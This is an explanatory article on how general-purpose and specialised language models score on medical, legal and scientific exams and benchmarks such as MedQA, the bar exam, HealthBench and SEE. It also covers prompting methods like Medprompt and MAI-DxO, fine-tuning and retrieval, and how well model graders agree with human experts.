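# How well general-purpose language models perform as experts in specialist fields, and as graders of expert work

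## What counts as expertise in a language model, and how it is measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing that includes medical textbooks, court judgments and physics papers, so one model can answer questions in all three fields. Since 2023 researchers have argued about how good those answers are by the standards of practitioners. This matters in practice because clinicians have begun to use language models in routine work, according to *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a study that ran 61 models through 30 medical tests. People also use models to mark expert work, such as exam answers, research proposals and the output of other models.

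Researchers have not agreed on what "expertise" means for a language model. They tend to use the word for whatever their study measured, so a good part of the disagreement over models' expertise is about the tests.

### General-purpose models and specialised systems

A general-purpose model is a language model trained on text from all fields and offered for any task. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is the standard early example.

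A specialised system is a model or product built for one field. One way to build one is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, often from that field. Another is retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents, such as statutes or treatment guidelines, and gives them to the model before it answers. Many systems use both. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes one, a small model for Japanese law with extra training and a retrieval component that draws mostly on statutes.

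"Specialised" describes how a system was developed, not how well it performs. Most specialised systems contain a general-purpose model.

### Exam questions, and the argument over GPT-4

The easiest way to test a model's expertise is to give it an existing exam for people. To compare systems, researchers turn such exams into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

Jin, Pan and colleagues introduced MedQA, a widely used medical benchmark, in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020). They gathered questions from medical licensing exams and mock tests in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The US part has 12,723 questions, of which 1,273 form the test set. Most describe a patient in a paragraph and ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. In one, a young man has had pain on urinating for three days, his urine contains white blood cells but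 the culture is negative, and he recently had unprotected sex on a trip. The options are lupus and the bacteria that cause chlamydia, tuberculosis and syphilis, and the correct answer is chlamydia. A system's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%, and the best system that Jin and colleagues tried in 2020 got 36.7%.

Three years later, GPT-4 did much better. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that it scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for American lawyers, and 163 on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. OpenAI put the bar score at about the 90th percentile of test takers, compared with about the 10th for the previous model, GPT-3.5.

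The medical results followed within days. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023), from Microsoft and OpenAI, tested GPT-4 on official practice material for the US medical licensing exam. With five sample questions in the prompt, GPT-4 answered about 87% correctly, where roughly 60% is a pass. On the four-option version of MedQA, it scored 81.4%, against 67.2% for Med-PaLM, a model that Google had adapted to medicine. GPT-4 had therefore outscored a medically trained model without medical training of its own, which many researchers had assumed a medical model needed. A prompting method called Medprompt later took GPT-4 past 90%, still with no medical training.

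The bar exam figure came under attack first. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, asked where the 90th percentile had come from. The body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its own. The likeliest origin was a chart from a February sitting in Illinois. People who failed in July make up much of the February crowd: in 2021 Illinois had 426 repeat takers that month and 284 first-timers. Repeat takers score lower, so a given score looks better in February. Martínez then placed the same GPT-4 scores among other groups of test takers and got these percentiles:

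| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(Among those who passed, the paper's abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile for the whole exam, but its table gives the 45th.) The bottom row is calculated by assuming that scores follow a bell curve, so the exact figures are approximate. But the gap between multiple choice and essays is wide in every row, and essays are closer to what lawyers do. Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but questioned how the essays had been marked. The researchers who ran the original simulation reject Martínez's conclusion, according to *Stellar or so-so?*, a VnExpress news report.

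All of this is now out of date. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports that a model answered every question correctly on an officially released LSAT. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) reports that the general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the highest recorded human scores on Indian entrance exams for law schools and judgeships. Professors at the University of Maryland gave their own law finals to OpenAI's o3 and graded it on the same curve as their students. It earned three A+s, an A, an A−, two B+s and a B, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s* (2025), whereas a version of GPT-4 had earned between B+ and D three semesters earlier. One of o3's weaker grades was due to its training data, which predated a Supreme Court ruling that overturned a central case in administrative law.

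The Maryland group repeated the exercise in spring 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.5. It did not noticeably outperform o3, according to ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?*. Models may have stopped improving at this kind of law, a possibility raised in TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026), or a final exam graded on a student curve may leave too little room above an A+ to show improvement. Warner and colleagues describe the older medical suites, including MedQA's, as mostly saturated, meaning the best models have little left to gain.

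Another problem with exams as evidence is contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. MedQA is exposed to it because its questions were already free online. OpenAI scored GPT-4 on each exam with and without the questions it had found in the training data, and reported the lower score. Nori and colleagues tried to make GPT-4 reproduce exam questions from memory. It never reproduced as much as half of the text of an official medical question, though it could reproduce 17% of the questions in a popular reading test almost word for word. They cautioned that failure to reproduce a text doesn't prove the text wasn't in the training data.

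Multiple-choice questions also reward test-taking skill. Nori and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 that could not process images, though about one practice question in seven referred to a picture or chart. With five examples in the prompt, it still got 70 to 80% of those questions right by working out which option best fitted the rest of the text. Medical students use this skill too, but it is different from being able to read an X-ray.

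Exams are attractive because they are verifiable tasks, meaning that a rule, a proof, a test or a known answer settles whether the result is correct. Even so, the questions and the scoring can be flawed. Warner and colleagues found that models lost marks for correct answers in the wrong format, and the physicians who checked their benchmark questions found one about how to treat a patient based on a heart tracing that was not included.

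### Open answers, blind comparisons and results in practice

Patients don't give doctors a list of answers to choose from, so researchers also test models on free-form answers, using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for scoring an answer. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI built with 262 physicians from 60 countries. It has 5,000 conversations about health, most of them generated by a language model from situations that physicians had listed. The model under test writes the next reply in each conversation. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria in all. Each criterion either adds points for something a good reply should include or subtracts points for something it should avoid.

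Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an open-source version of the test, illustrates the scoring with a diabetic woman who fears needles and whose doctor wants her to start insulin. A reply earns 5 points for explaining why she needs insulin, 7 for telling her how to monitor her safety, 6 for addressing her fear of needles and 4 for sending her to her doctor about the dose, for a maximum of 22. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. A reply that covers everything except the fear of needles but invents clinical information gets 5 + 7 + 4 − 8 = 8 points, so its score is 8/22, or 0.36. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations.

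A HealthBench score of 0.5 means that replies earned about half of the points that physicians thought worth awarding, not that half of the replies were correct. Completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria and accuracy for 33%, so a comprehensive reply has an advantage over a short correct one.

A second language model, rather than physicians, checks each new model's answers against HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, one criterion at a time, and the choice of that grader can affect the scores. When Inspect Evals reran the benchmark with GPT-4o mini as the grader, GPT-4o scored 0.32, the same as in OpenAI's original results, but GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.22, where OpenAI had reported 0.16. The grader may not fully explain the gap, but a difference of that size is a reason not to compare HealthBench scores from different set-ups.

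When an open question has one right result, such as the name of a disease, a reference answer can replace a rubric. The marker compares each response with this answer, which people have accepted as correct. Some reference answers are wrong. Warner and colleagues noticed that some recent models have enough medical knowledge to correct these errors, which the researchers count as both a benefit and a problem.

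Another approach is blind comparison, which doesn't use points. Human experts see two answers to the same question, without knowing where either came from, and say which is better. In a 2023 OpenAI test of this kind, which showed the answers in random order, people preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts. But the judges were hired labelers asked to pick what the user would have wanted, which is a sensible way to measure helpfulness but not expertise in medicine or law. With specialists as judges, a blind comparison can catch faults that no rubric writer thought of, but it is slow and expensive. It also yields only a ranking, so the better answer may still be dangerous.

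The most useful evidence would show what happens in practice, such as whether patients recover sooner when their doctor uses the model, or whether a contract prepared with it holds up. In a report on a dispute over medical AI tools, JMIR, a publisher of digital health journals, asked whether real-world evidence supports their use in the clinic. There is little such evidence, because developers replace the model during the time a patient trial takes, and because it is hard to separate the model's contribution from the doctor's.

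Simulated workplaces partly fill the gap. Warner and colleagues include MedAgentBench, an artificial hospital record system with 100 patient profiles taken from real, anonymized records. The model has to look up test results, check how recent they are and place orders. It gets only one attempt at each task, because even one mistake may be unacceptable in a hospital.

### Accuracy, reliability, calibration and breadth

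Most reported scores measure accuracy, or how often a system is right. Two equally accurate systems can still differ a good deal in how much people should trust them.

Reliability is whether a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded or asked again. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. *XLaw-JP-27B* reports four single runs of its system on the Japanese bar exam. All scored well above the required total, with between 98 and 113 points, but two would have failed because they scored 18 and 19 out of 50 in constitutional law, where the minimum is 20. Choosing each answer by a vote across several runs fixed this, but took more computation.

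Scores can also depend on how a model is tested. Martínez found that GPT-4 did significantly better on the multiple-choice bar questions when the prompt included worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, while changing the amount of randomness made no significant difference. Newer models seem less sensitive to such changes on this kind of test. Ku tried different prompts, shuffled the answer options and sampled repeated responses from eight reasoning models, and found no meaningful effect on their LSAT performance. That may not hold for every strong model, though. Warner and colleagues found that the order of the options affected particularly smaller models, but also Grok 4, which was among the best performers on their verifiable medical tasks.

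Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Nori and colleagues measured calibration by grouping answers according to the probability the model assigned to its chosen option, then counting how many in each group were right. GPT-4 was right 93% of the time in the group where its average confidence was 96%, while GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar confidence.

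Calibration can matter more to a user than a few points of accuracy. A doctor can work with a model that often reports low confidence, provided it does so on the answers most likely to be wrong. GPT-3.5's confidence was almost no help in deciding when to check. A serious limit of the method is that it needs a fixed set of options to assign probabilities to. Nori and colleagues called the calibration of long written answers an open research problem.

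Breadth is the number of fields in which a system keeps up a given level. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark in 57 subjects, but an average over 57 subjects can be high even when several of the scores are low. The same report put GPT-4 in the top 1% on a biology olympiad exam, between the 8th and 22nd percentile on a school exam in English literature, and below the 5th percentile in competitive programming. A system specialised in one field can also be uneven within it. The final version of the Japanese law system got 87% of the points in civil law and 49% in constitutional law, where it did no better than the model its builders had started from. They suggest that constitutional questions depend on case law, so a collection of statutes helps least with them.

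### Model graders, and how to tell whether they agree with people

HealthBench uses a model grader, a language model that scores or ranks answers or documents, to mark replies. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, found 134 studies that used model graders in medicine alone, all from 2023 or later.

Models grade answers in two main ways. In pairwise choice, the model is given two answers and picks the better one, much as an expert would in a blind comparison. In rubric scoring, it is given one answer and a list of criteria, and gives a mark for each criterion or for the whole answer. Pairwise choice needs no agreed scale, but it produces a winner even when both answers are poor. Rubric scores show how good an answer is on a set scale, and they can be compared across studies if the rubric captures what matters.

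Li and colleagues list the known biases. A grader may favour the first answer, the longer one, fluent prose with weak reasoning, or the output of a related model. Researchers can counter some of these biases by shuffling the order, hiding the source, controlling for length, and combining several graders' verdicts. The bias toward fluent but weak reasoning is harder to counter, because none of these measures removes it when the same passage misleads every grader.

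One way to check a grader is to have human experts mark the same answers and count how often they agree with it. The raw percentage is misleading because a grader that accepts every answer without reading it will still agree 80% of the time with an expert who accepts 80% of answers.

Chance-corrected agreement removes this effect. It measures how far two raters agree beyond what their rating habits would produce by luck. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa:

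κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each gave each mark as often as they do now, but at random. The numerator is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, negative when it is worse than chance, and 0 when it equals chance, as it does for the grader that accepts everything.

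If two raters each accept 80% of answers, by chance they would both accept an answer 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both reject it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.68. If they actually agree on 83% of answers, κ = (0.83 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.15 / 0.32, or about 0.47. That is "moderate" on a widely used scale, though the scale's cut-offs are a matter of opinion.

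An agreement rate of 83% is less impressive when broken down into counts. With 200 answers, each rater accepts 160 and rejects 40. They agree on 143 acceptances and 23 rejections, so each rater rejects only 23 of the 40 answers that the other rejects. This matters because the usual reason for having a grader is to catch bad answers. If each rater had accepted half of the answers, the same 83% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.66.

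Kappa can mislead in the other direction, by being low despite high agreement, when nearly all cases fall into one category. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, a study of a psychiatric care checklist, raters agreed 97% of the time on one item, but kappa was 0.027 (using a related version for more than two raters). The ratings varied so little that they gave little evidence of whether the raters could tell cases apart. It is best to have both percent agreement and kappa, along with the share of answers each rater accepts.

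### Three views

Some argue that a sufficiently strong general-purpose model is expert enough for most specialist work, and that building a separate system for each field gains little. Others hold that specialist fields need specialised systems, because broad training leaves gaps that matter in professional work. A third group argues that high test scores do not amount to expertise in either kind of system.

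Some of the questions in dispute can be tested by measurement. They include whether specialised products beat general-purpose models on the same questions, how far a model's level in one field carries over to another, and whether that level holds in scientific writing, where a fluent sentence can be wrong in ways only a specialist would notice. The rest concern grading, namely whether model graders agree with human experts, whether a model can mark work it could not have done itself, and whether it can judge the quality of research that has no answer key.

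## The view that one broad model is expert enough

In 2022 and early 2023, most researchers expected that the best model for a specialist field would be one trained for that field. Microsoft had trained BioGPT on biomedical literature, Google had Med-PaLM, and in March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT. Earlier results supported this expectation. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) noted in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* that biomedical training gave the first generation of language models a clear advantage on biomedical tasks.

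People who think that one broad model is expert enough argue that this advantage was limited to small models. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so it makes sense to use its capacity for medicine. A large model's training data already includes most of the medical text anyone could add. Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, pointed out that research groups have little field-specific data and may struggle to find any that the big AI companies haven't already used.

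Supporters of this view also argue that reasoning transfers between fields. Much of diagnosis involves considering several explanations and looking for evidence against the favoured one, and training on mathematics or law might make a model better at this. Hard cases also often span several specialties. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a Microsoft study, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) wrote that the leading models "combine the generalist's range with specialists' depth", which they thought no single doctor could be expected to do.

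The pace of releases also favors methods that don't change the model itself, because they can be applied to a new model as soon as it comes out. A fine-tuned model stays at roughly the same level until someone repeats the tuning on a newer base.

### Medprompt

GPT-4 had outscored Med-PaLM, but Google's next medical model, Med-PaLM 2, scored about five points higher on MedQA than GPT-4 had with a simple prompt. Nori, Lee and their colleagues at Microsoft then raised GPT-4's score above Med-PaLM 2's without further training. Their method, Medprompt, changes only GPT-4's prompts and how software combines its answers.

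The preparation uses practice questions with known answers. A small separate model converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for questions with similar meanings. GPT-4 then writes step-by-step reasoning for each practice question and gives an answer. If the answer is wrong, the software discards the question, on the assumption that the reasoning can't be trusted. If it is right, the software stores the question with its embedding, reasoning and answer. (Bad reasoning sometimes leads to a right answer, and this filter doesn't catch that.)

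For each test question, Medprompt then does the following:

1. It computes the question's embedding and finds the five stored questions closest to it. The distance between two embeddings u and v is 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 0 when they point in the same direction.
2. It puts those five questions into the prompt, along with GPT-4's own reasoning and answers, and adds the test question at the end. GPT-4 follows the pattern by reasoning first and then choosing an option.
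3. It runs the question five times, shuffling the answer options each time, and takes the most common answer. GPT-4 slightly favours some positions in a list, and an option that it chose only for its position is unlikely to win the vote.

These are some of the results, in percent correct:

| Test | Med-PaLM 2 | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4 with Medprompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA | 86.5 | 81.4 | 90.2 |
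| MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) | 72.3 | 72.4 | 79.1 |
| PubMedQA (questions on research abstracts) | 81.8 | 75.2 | 82.0 |
| College medicine, from MMLU | 83.2 | 76.9 | 89.0 |

With Medprompt, GPT-4 matched or beat Med-PaLM 2 on all nine tests the Microsoft group tried, though its lead on PubMedQA was only one question in 500. If anything, the conditions favoured Med-PaLM 2. Google had fine-tuned it on parts of these benchmarks and reported its best result from several prompting strategies, some of which called the model 44 times per question, compared with five for Medprompt.

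More surprisingly, GPT-4 did better on MedQA with worked examples it had written itself than with those clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2, scoring 86.9% rather than 83.8%. The method is not specific to medicine. On eight further sets of questions, in subjects including law, accounting, philosophy and electrical engineering, it added an average of 7.3 points to GPT-4's score with no examples, compared with 7.1 on the original medical tests.

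Still, Medprompt does use medical material. It looks up similar exam questions with known answers, which is close to retrieval. The result is therefore evidence against the need for medical training, but not against the need for medical sources. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), a follow-up, acknowledges that fields such as medicine require more adaptation for real-world use, and proposes doing it while the model is running. In the original study, Nori and colleagues thought that fine-tuning might add to what prompting achieves, and they warned against treating multiple-choice scores as evidence of value in a clinic.

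### Medical models against their general-purpose relatives

Dorfner and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in 2024. They took medical models that other groups had fine-tuned from freely available general-purpose models, and tested them against general-purpose models of the same family and size. They expected the medical versions to win. To limit contamination, they chose recent material that the medical models had probably not trained on, including 347 multiple-choice questions on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. These are the scores on those cases (7B means 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model):

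| General-purpose model | Score | Medical model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.3% | OpenBioLLM-8B | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 74.6% | OpenBioLLM-70B | 74.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.4% | BioMistral-7B | 37.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.4% | JSL-MedMNX-7B | 46.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 43.5% | ClinicalCamel-70b | 38.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 43.5% | Med42-70b | 56.5% |

Medical tuning raised Med42's score by 13 points, so tuning can work, but most of the other models gained nothing or got worse. The damage was clearer on tasks that depend less on medical knowledge. One test measured whether a model could detect that long patient records lacked necessary information. Llama 3 70B scored 91.7 and OpenBioLLM-70B scored 62.9.

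Dorfner and colleagues suspected catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses general abilities while it learns new material. Some of their lowest scores fit that explanation. PMC-Llama-7B, an older medical model, got 2.3% on the journal's cases, far worse than guessing. A model that knew no medicine would do better if it could reliably name an option, so PMC-Llama-7B probably lacked the ability to give a usable answer.

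All of these models are now obsolete, but general-purpose models still lead on a much newer test. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEE, a benchmark of 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. Researchers in those fields wrote the questions from published papers and their own laboratory data. A typical question asks what one can conclude from a spectrum, a microscope image or similar evidence. Questions that a model could answer from the text alone were rewritten or dropped.

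Four science-specialised models averaged 25.0% on SEE, while 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3%. The best general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%. The best specialised model scored 29.0%, higher than several of the general-purpose models. Han and most of the other contributors work at Alibaba, whose general-purpose Qwen models were among those tested. Han and colleagues note that leading general-purpose models have also beaten specialised ones in clinical medicine.

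SEE gives less support to the idea that reasoning transfers. Across all 28 models, average accuracy was 38.6% on questions within one discipline and 32.0% on questions that spanned several. If broad training let a model combine fields easily, the drop would probably be smaller, although the questions that span disciplines may simply be harder. A score of 54.9% is also poor for a system that is supposed to be expert enough.

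### Are these fair comparisons?

One objection to these comparisons is that a large new model will beat a small old one regardless of what either was trained on. GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 came from different companies and differed in much more than medical training. On SEE, the general-purpose group included the flagship models of the largest AI companies, while all four specialised models belonged to a single family, Intern. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate specialisation from differences in scale, training or settings. Measuring what training in a field adds would require training a copy of a strong model on that field and comparing it with the original. Dorfner and colleagues came closest to this, and their results were mixed.

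Defenders of the broad model can reply that the differences in size and age come with specialising. Tuning a finished model takes time and money, and meanwhile the next general-purpose model comes out. Scores from 2024 show that this can quickly wipe out a gain. Med42-70b, the standout success of medical tuning, scored 56.5% on the *New England Journal* cases. The smaller Llama 3 model, from the next generation, scored 64.3% with no medical tuning and about a ninth of the parameters.

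A hospital choosing between products this year therefore has good reason to look at the newest general-purpose model first. But the reply doesn't show how much medical training would improve that same model, and Med42's 13-point gain suggests that it could help.

### Comparisons with doctors

The view also depends on comparisons with people, because a model can beat other models without being an expert. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 models, general-purpose models that reason at length before answering. One experiment used the records of 76 real patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At three points in each patient's stay, o1 and two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) listed the likely diagnoses from the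 text available at that point. Two other attending physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. When asked to guess, they nearly always said they couldn't tell.

The table gives the share of patients for whom each list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it:

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
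| Seen by the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, when the least information was available, o1 was right for 51 patients, while the two physicians were right for 42 and 38. By admission, o1's lead over the better physician had shrunk to two patients.

Another experiment supports the argument about frequent releases. On five cases about managing a patient's care, the median score was 34% for physicians with their usual resources, 42% for GPT-4 and 89% for o1-preview, an early version of the newer general-purpose model o1. But o1-preview was no better than GPT-4 or the physicians at listing the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

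The study also has larger limits. Everyone in it worked from text alone, whereas a doctor in an emergency room can see and hear how much distress a patient is in. Brodeur and colleagues also note that emergency decisions often concern whom to treat first and where to send them, rather than the diagnosis. They describe the emergency experiment as a proof of concept and want trials with patients.

### How MAI-DxO turns a general model into a diagnostician

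A doctor normally has to find out the facts of a case before diagnosing it. Microsoft's 2025 study tested this with 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or model starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file acts as gatekeeper and reveals a finding only when asked for it specifically. If someone orders a test that isn't in the file, the gatekeeper makes up a result consistent with the case, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order.

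Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a procedure in which a general-purpose model plays five doctors in turn. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates it after every finding. The second chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish between those diagnoses. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors and inconsistencies. After the five debate, the model asks a question, orders tests or gives its diagnosis.

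One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the MAI-DxO procedure, OpenAI's o3 focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. With the procedure, the model considered poisons available in a hospital, starting in the first round, and asked the patient about hand sanitizer. It reached the right diagnosis for $795.

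Across all the cases, o3 alone was right 78.6% of the time at an average cost of $7,850. The standard version of MAI-DxO cut the cost to $4,735 and raised accuracy to 81.9%, though that increase wasn't statistically significant. A version with several panels working in parallel reached 85.5%. So o3 had nearly all of the accuracy on its own, and the procedure mainly saved money, although weaker models gained more from it.

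The 21 physicians, all generalists from the United States or Britain with a median of 12 years' experience, averaged 19.9%. They could take as long as they liked and order any test, but they could not use search engines, language models or any other online medical source, partly because the cases and their answers are on the internet. Nori and colleagues acknowledged that a real doctor would look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist.

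The version published in *Science* in October 2026 relaxed these rules. MAI-DxO got 83% of the journal's cases right, while physicians got 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet search (박, 2026, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report). On cases from American emergency departments, the system got 80% and physicians 47%. Begeek's *DxO* (2026), a French news report, adds that the results depend heavily on the underlying model and that the procedure itself brought only limited gains on emergency cases.

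Access to references clearly mattered, and the physicians were still far behind. But they were all generalists, working on cases that a hospital would give to specialists or a team. The 2025 study also had no healthy patients among its journal cases, so it couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who has none.

MAI-DxO supports the broad-model view because nobody trained its underlying model for diagnosis. Microsoft developed the procedure mostly on GPT-4.1, and it also raised the accuracy of models from several other companies. But one could also call MAI-DxO a specialised system, since physicians helped design it and it only does diagnosis.

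### What the view implies for grading

If a broad model is expert enough to do the work, it should be able to grade it too. One strong general-purpose model could then mark answers in medicine, law and chemistry, so nobody would need to train a separate grader for each field. The marking should also improve whenever a better model comes out.

Microsoft's 2025 study already used a grader of this kind. o3 scored each diagnosis by comparing it with the published one on a five-point scale written by physicians, and a 4 or 5 counted as correct. Physicians at Microsoft independently graded 112 of the same diagnoses. Their agreement with o3, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.87 for diagnoses made by doctors and 0.70 for those made by MAI-DxO. The physicians disagreed with o3 on five diagnoses and thought it had been too strict on four of them. This is some evidence that o3 wasn't too lenient with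 a system that itself ran on o3, though five disagreements are too few to be sure.

However, the grader had the correct diagnosis and the whole case file. Recognizing that two differently worded diagnoses mean the same disease takes some medical knowledge, but much less than working out the disease. Without a reference answer, a grader must rely on its own knowledge. If the same broad model both writes and grades the answers, it may well approve mistakes it would have made itself.

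## The view that specialist fields need specialised systems

Supporters of specialised systems expect such mistakes, because they think broad training covers each specialist field thinly. Lawyers and doctors rely heavily on documents that never become public, such as negotiated contracts and patient records. The public texts of any one field make up only a small part of a general-purpose model's training data, and they include outdated versions as well as current ones. Each field also has its own standards for a good answer. A lawyer has to back a claim with a legal authority, and a doctor has to rule out a dangerous condition even when a harmless one is more likely.

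Experts also use judgement that they rarely write down. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), a study from Anthropic, lists some of the choices a protein designer makes before ordering anything from a laboratory: which part of the target to aim at, which software to use, how strictly to filter the candidates, and whether another round is worth the extra computation. Published papers report the results of such choices more often than the reasons.

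Medical work also involves long sequences of decisions. In *CP-Env*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a simulated hospital in which a model takes a patient through triage, a specialist consultation, tests and treatment. Most of the models they tested struggled, inventing facts or losing diagnostic details along the way. An exam question that supplies all the facts in one paragraph can't reveal this weakness.

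Even OpenAI, which sells general-purpose models, released a specialised one, GPT-Rosalind, for biology and drug discovery in April 2026. It beat GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's tests of chemistry, experiment design and other skills, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. But OpenAI chose the tests. Its *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* also credits the model with better use of scientific tools as well as deeper knowledge, so it is hard to say how much the knowledge contributed.

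### How developers specialise a model

A general-purpose model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage of training in which it learns to predict the next word. Continued pretraining resumes this process on text from one field, so the model picks up the field's vocabulary, facts and typical phrasing. This training needs no labelled examples and usually changes all of the model's parameters. OpenAI made GPT-4b micro this way, by further training a scaled-down GPT-4o on protein data. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* reports that larger versions trained on more data got predictably better at protein benchmarks, but cautions that such benchmarks are often of limited value.

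Fine-tuning on labelled examples uses pairs of questions and good answers. The model still learns by predicting the next word, but developers usually count only its errors on the answer. This mostly teaches the model what to include in a response, in what order and in what format. Developers often combine fine-tuning with continued pretraining. *IndustryLLM* (2026) describes a model for industrial purchasing that was trained with continued pretraining and then fine-tuning.

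Low-rank adapters are a cheaper way to fine-tune. Much of a language model consists of large tables of numbers, or matrices. The developer freezes each matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, they hold 65,536 numbers between them, or 0.4% as many. A company can therefore keep one general-purpose model and attach a small adapter for each field. But adapters restrict what the model can learn, and according to *Finetune Once* (2025), they still do worse in unfamiliar fields than training all the parameters.

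Retrieval adds a search system to the product and leaves the model unchanged. Software splits the field's documents into passages and compares each passage's embedding with the question's, as Medprompt does with practice questions. The software then puts the closest passages into the prompt, each with a label. The model writes an answer and cites the label of the passage behind each claim, so the user can check the claim against the passage.

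The main advantage of retrieval is that someone can update the product by replacing a document. Retrieval could have given o3 the Supreme Court ruling that was missing from its training data when it took the Maryland law exam. But the search can miss the right passage, and the model can cite a passage that doesn't support its claim. In the simulated hospital, models could search PubMed, a database of medical papers, but Zhu and colleagues found that the best models relied less on their tools and more on what they had already learned. Retrieval may therefore add less to a strong model on well-known material, but even a strong model can't know what is in a confidential or brand-new document it hasn't been given. The medical studies NOHARM and Real-POCQi provide evidence on whether specialised products give better answers.

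### Breadth against depth

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the word that actually comes next. For a model trained on many fields, the total loss is a weighted sum:

L = Σ wᵢLᵢ

Here Lᵢ is the average loss on text from field i, and wᵢ is that field's share of the training text. The weights add up to 1. If medicine makes up 2% of the text, its weight is 0.02, and most of the training loss comes from other fields. Fine-tuning only on medical examples raises the weight for medicine to 1 and lowers every other weight to 0.

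What happens to law when this model trains on medicine? Each training step moves the parameters a small distance η in the direction that lowers the medical loss fastest. To a first approximation, the legal loss changes by

ΔL_law ≈ −η (∇L_law · ∇L_med)

The gradient ∇L lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. If the two gradients point in mostly the same direction, the product in brackets is positive and the model gets better at law too. If the product is negative, the model gets worse at law, and because law now has no weight, nothing in the training corrects the damage. Over thousands of steps this can produce the catastrophic forgetting that Dorfner and colleagues suspected in medical models. *Learn More, Forget Less* (2025) describes the same problem in models tuned for medicine, finance and law.

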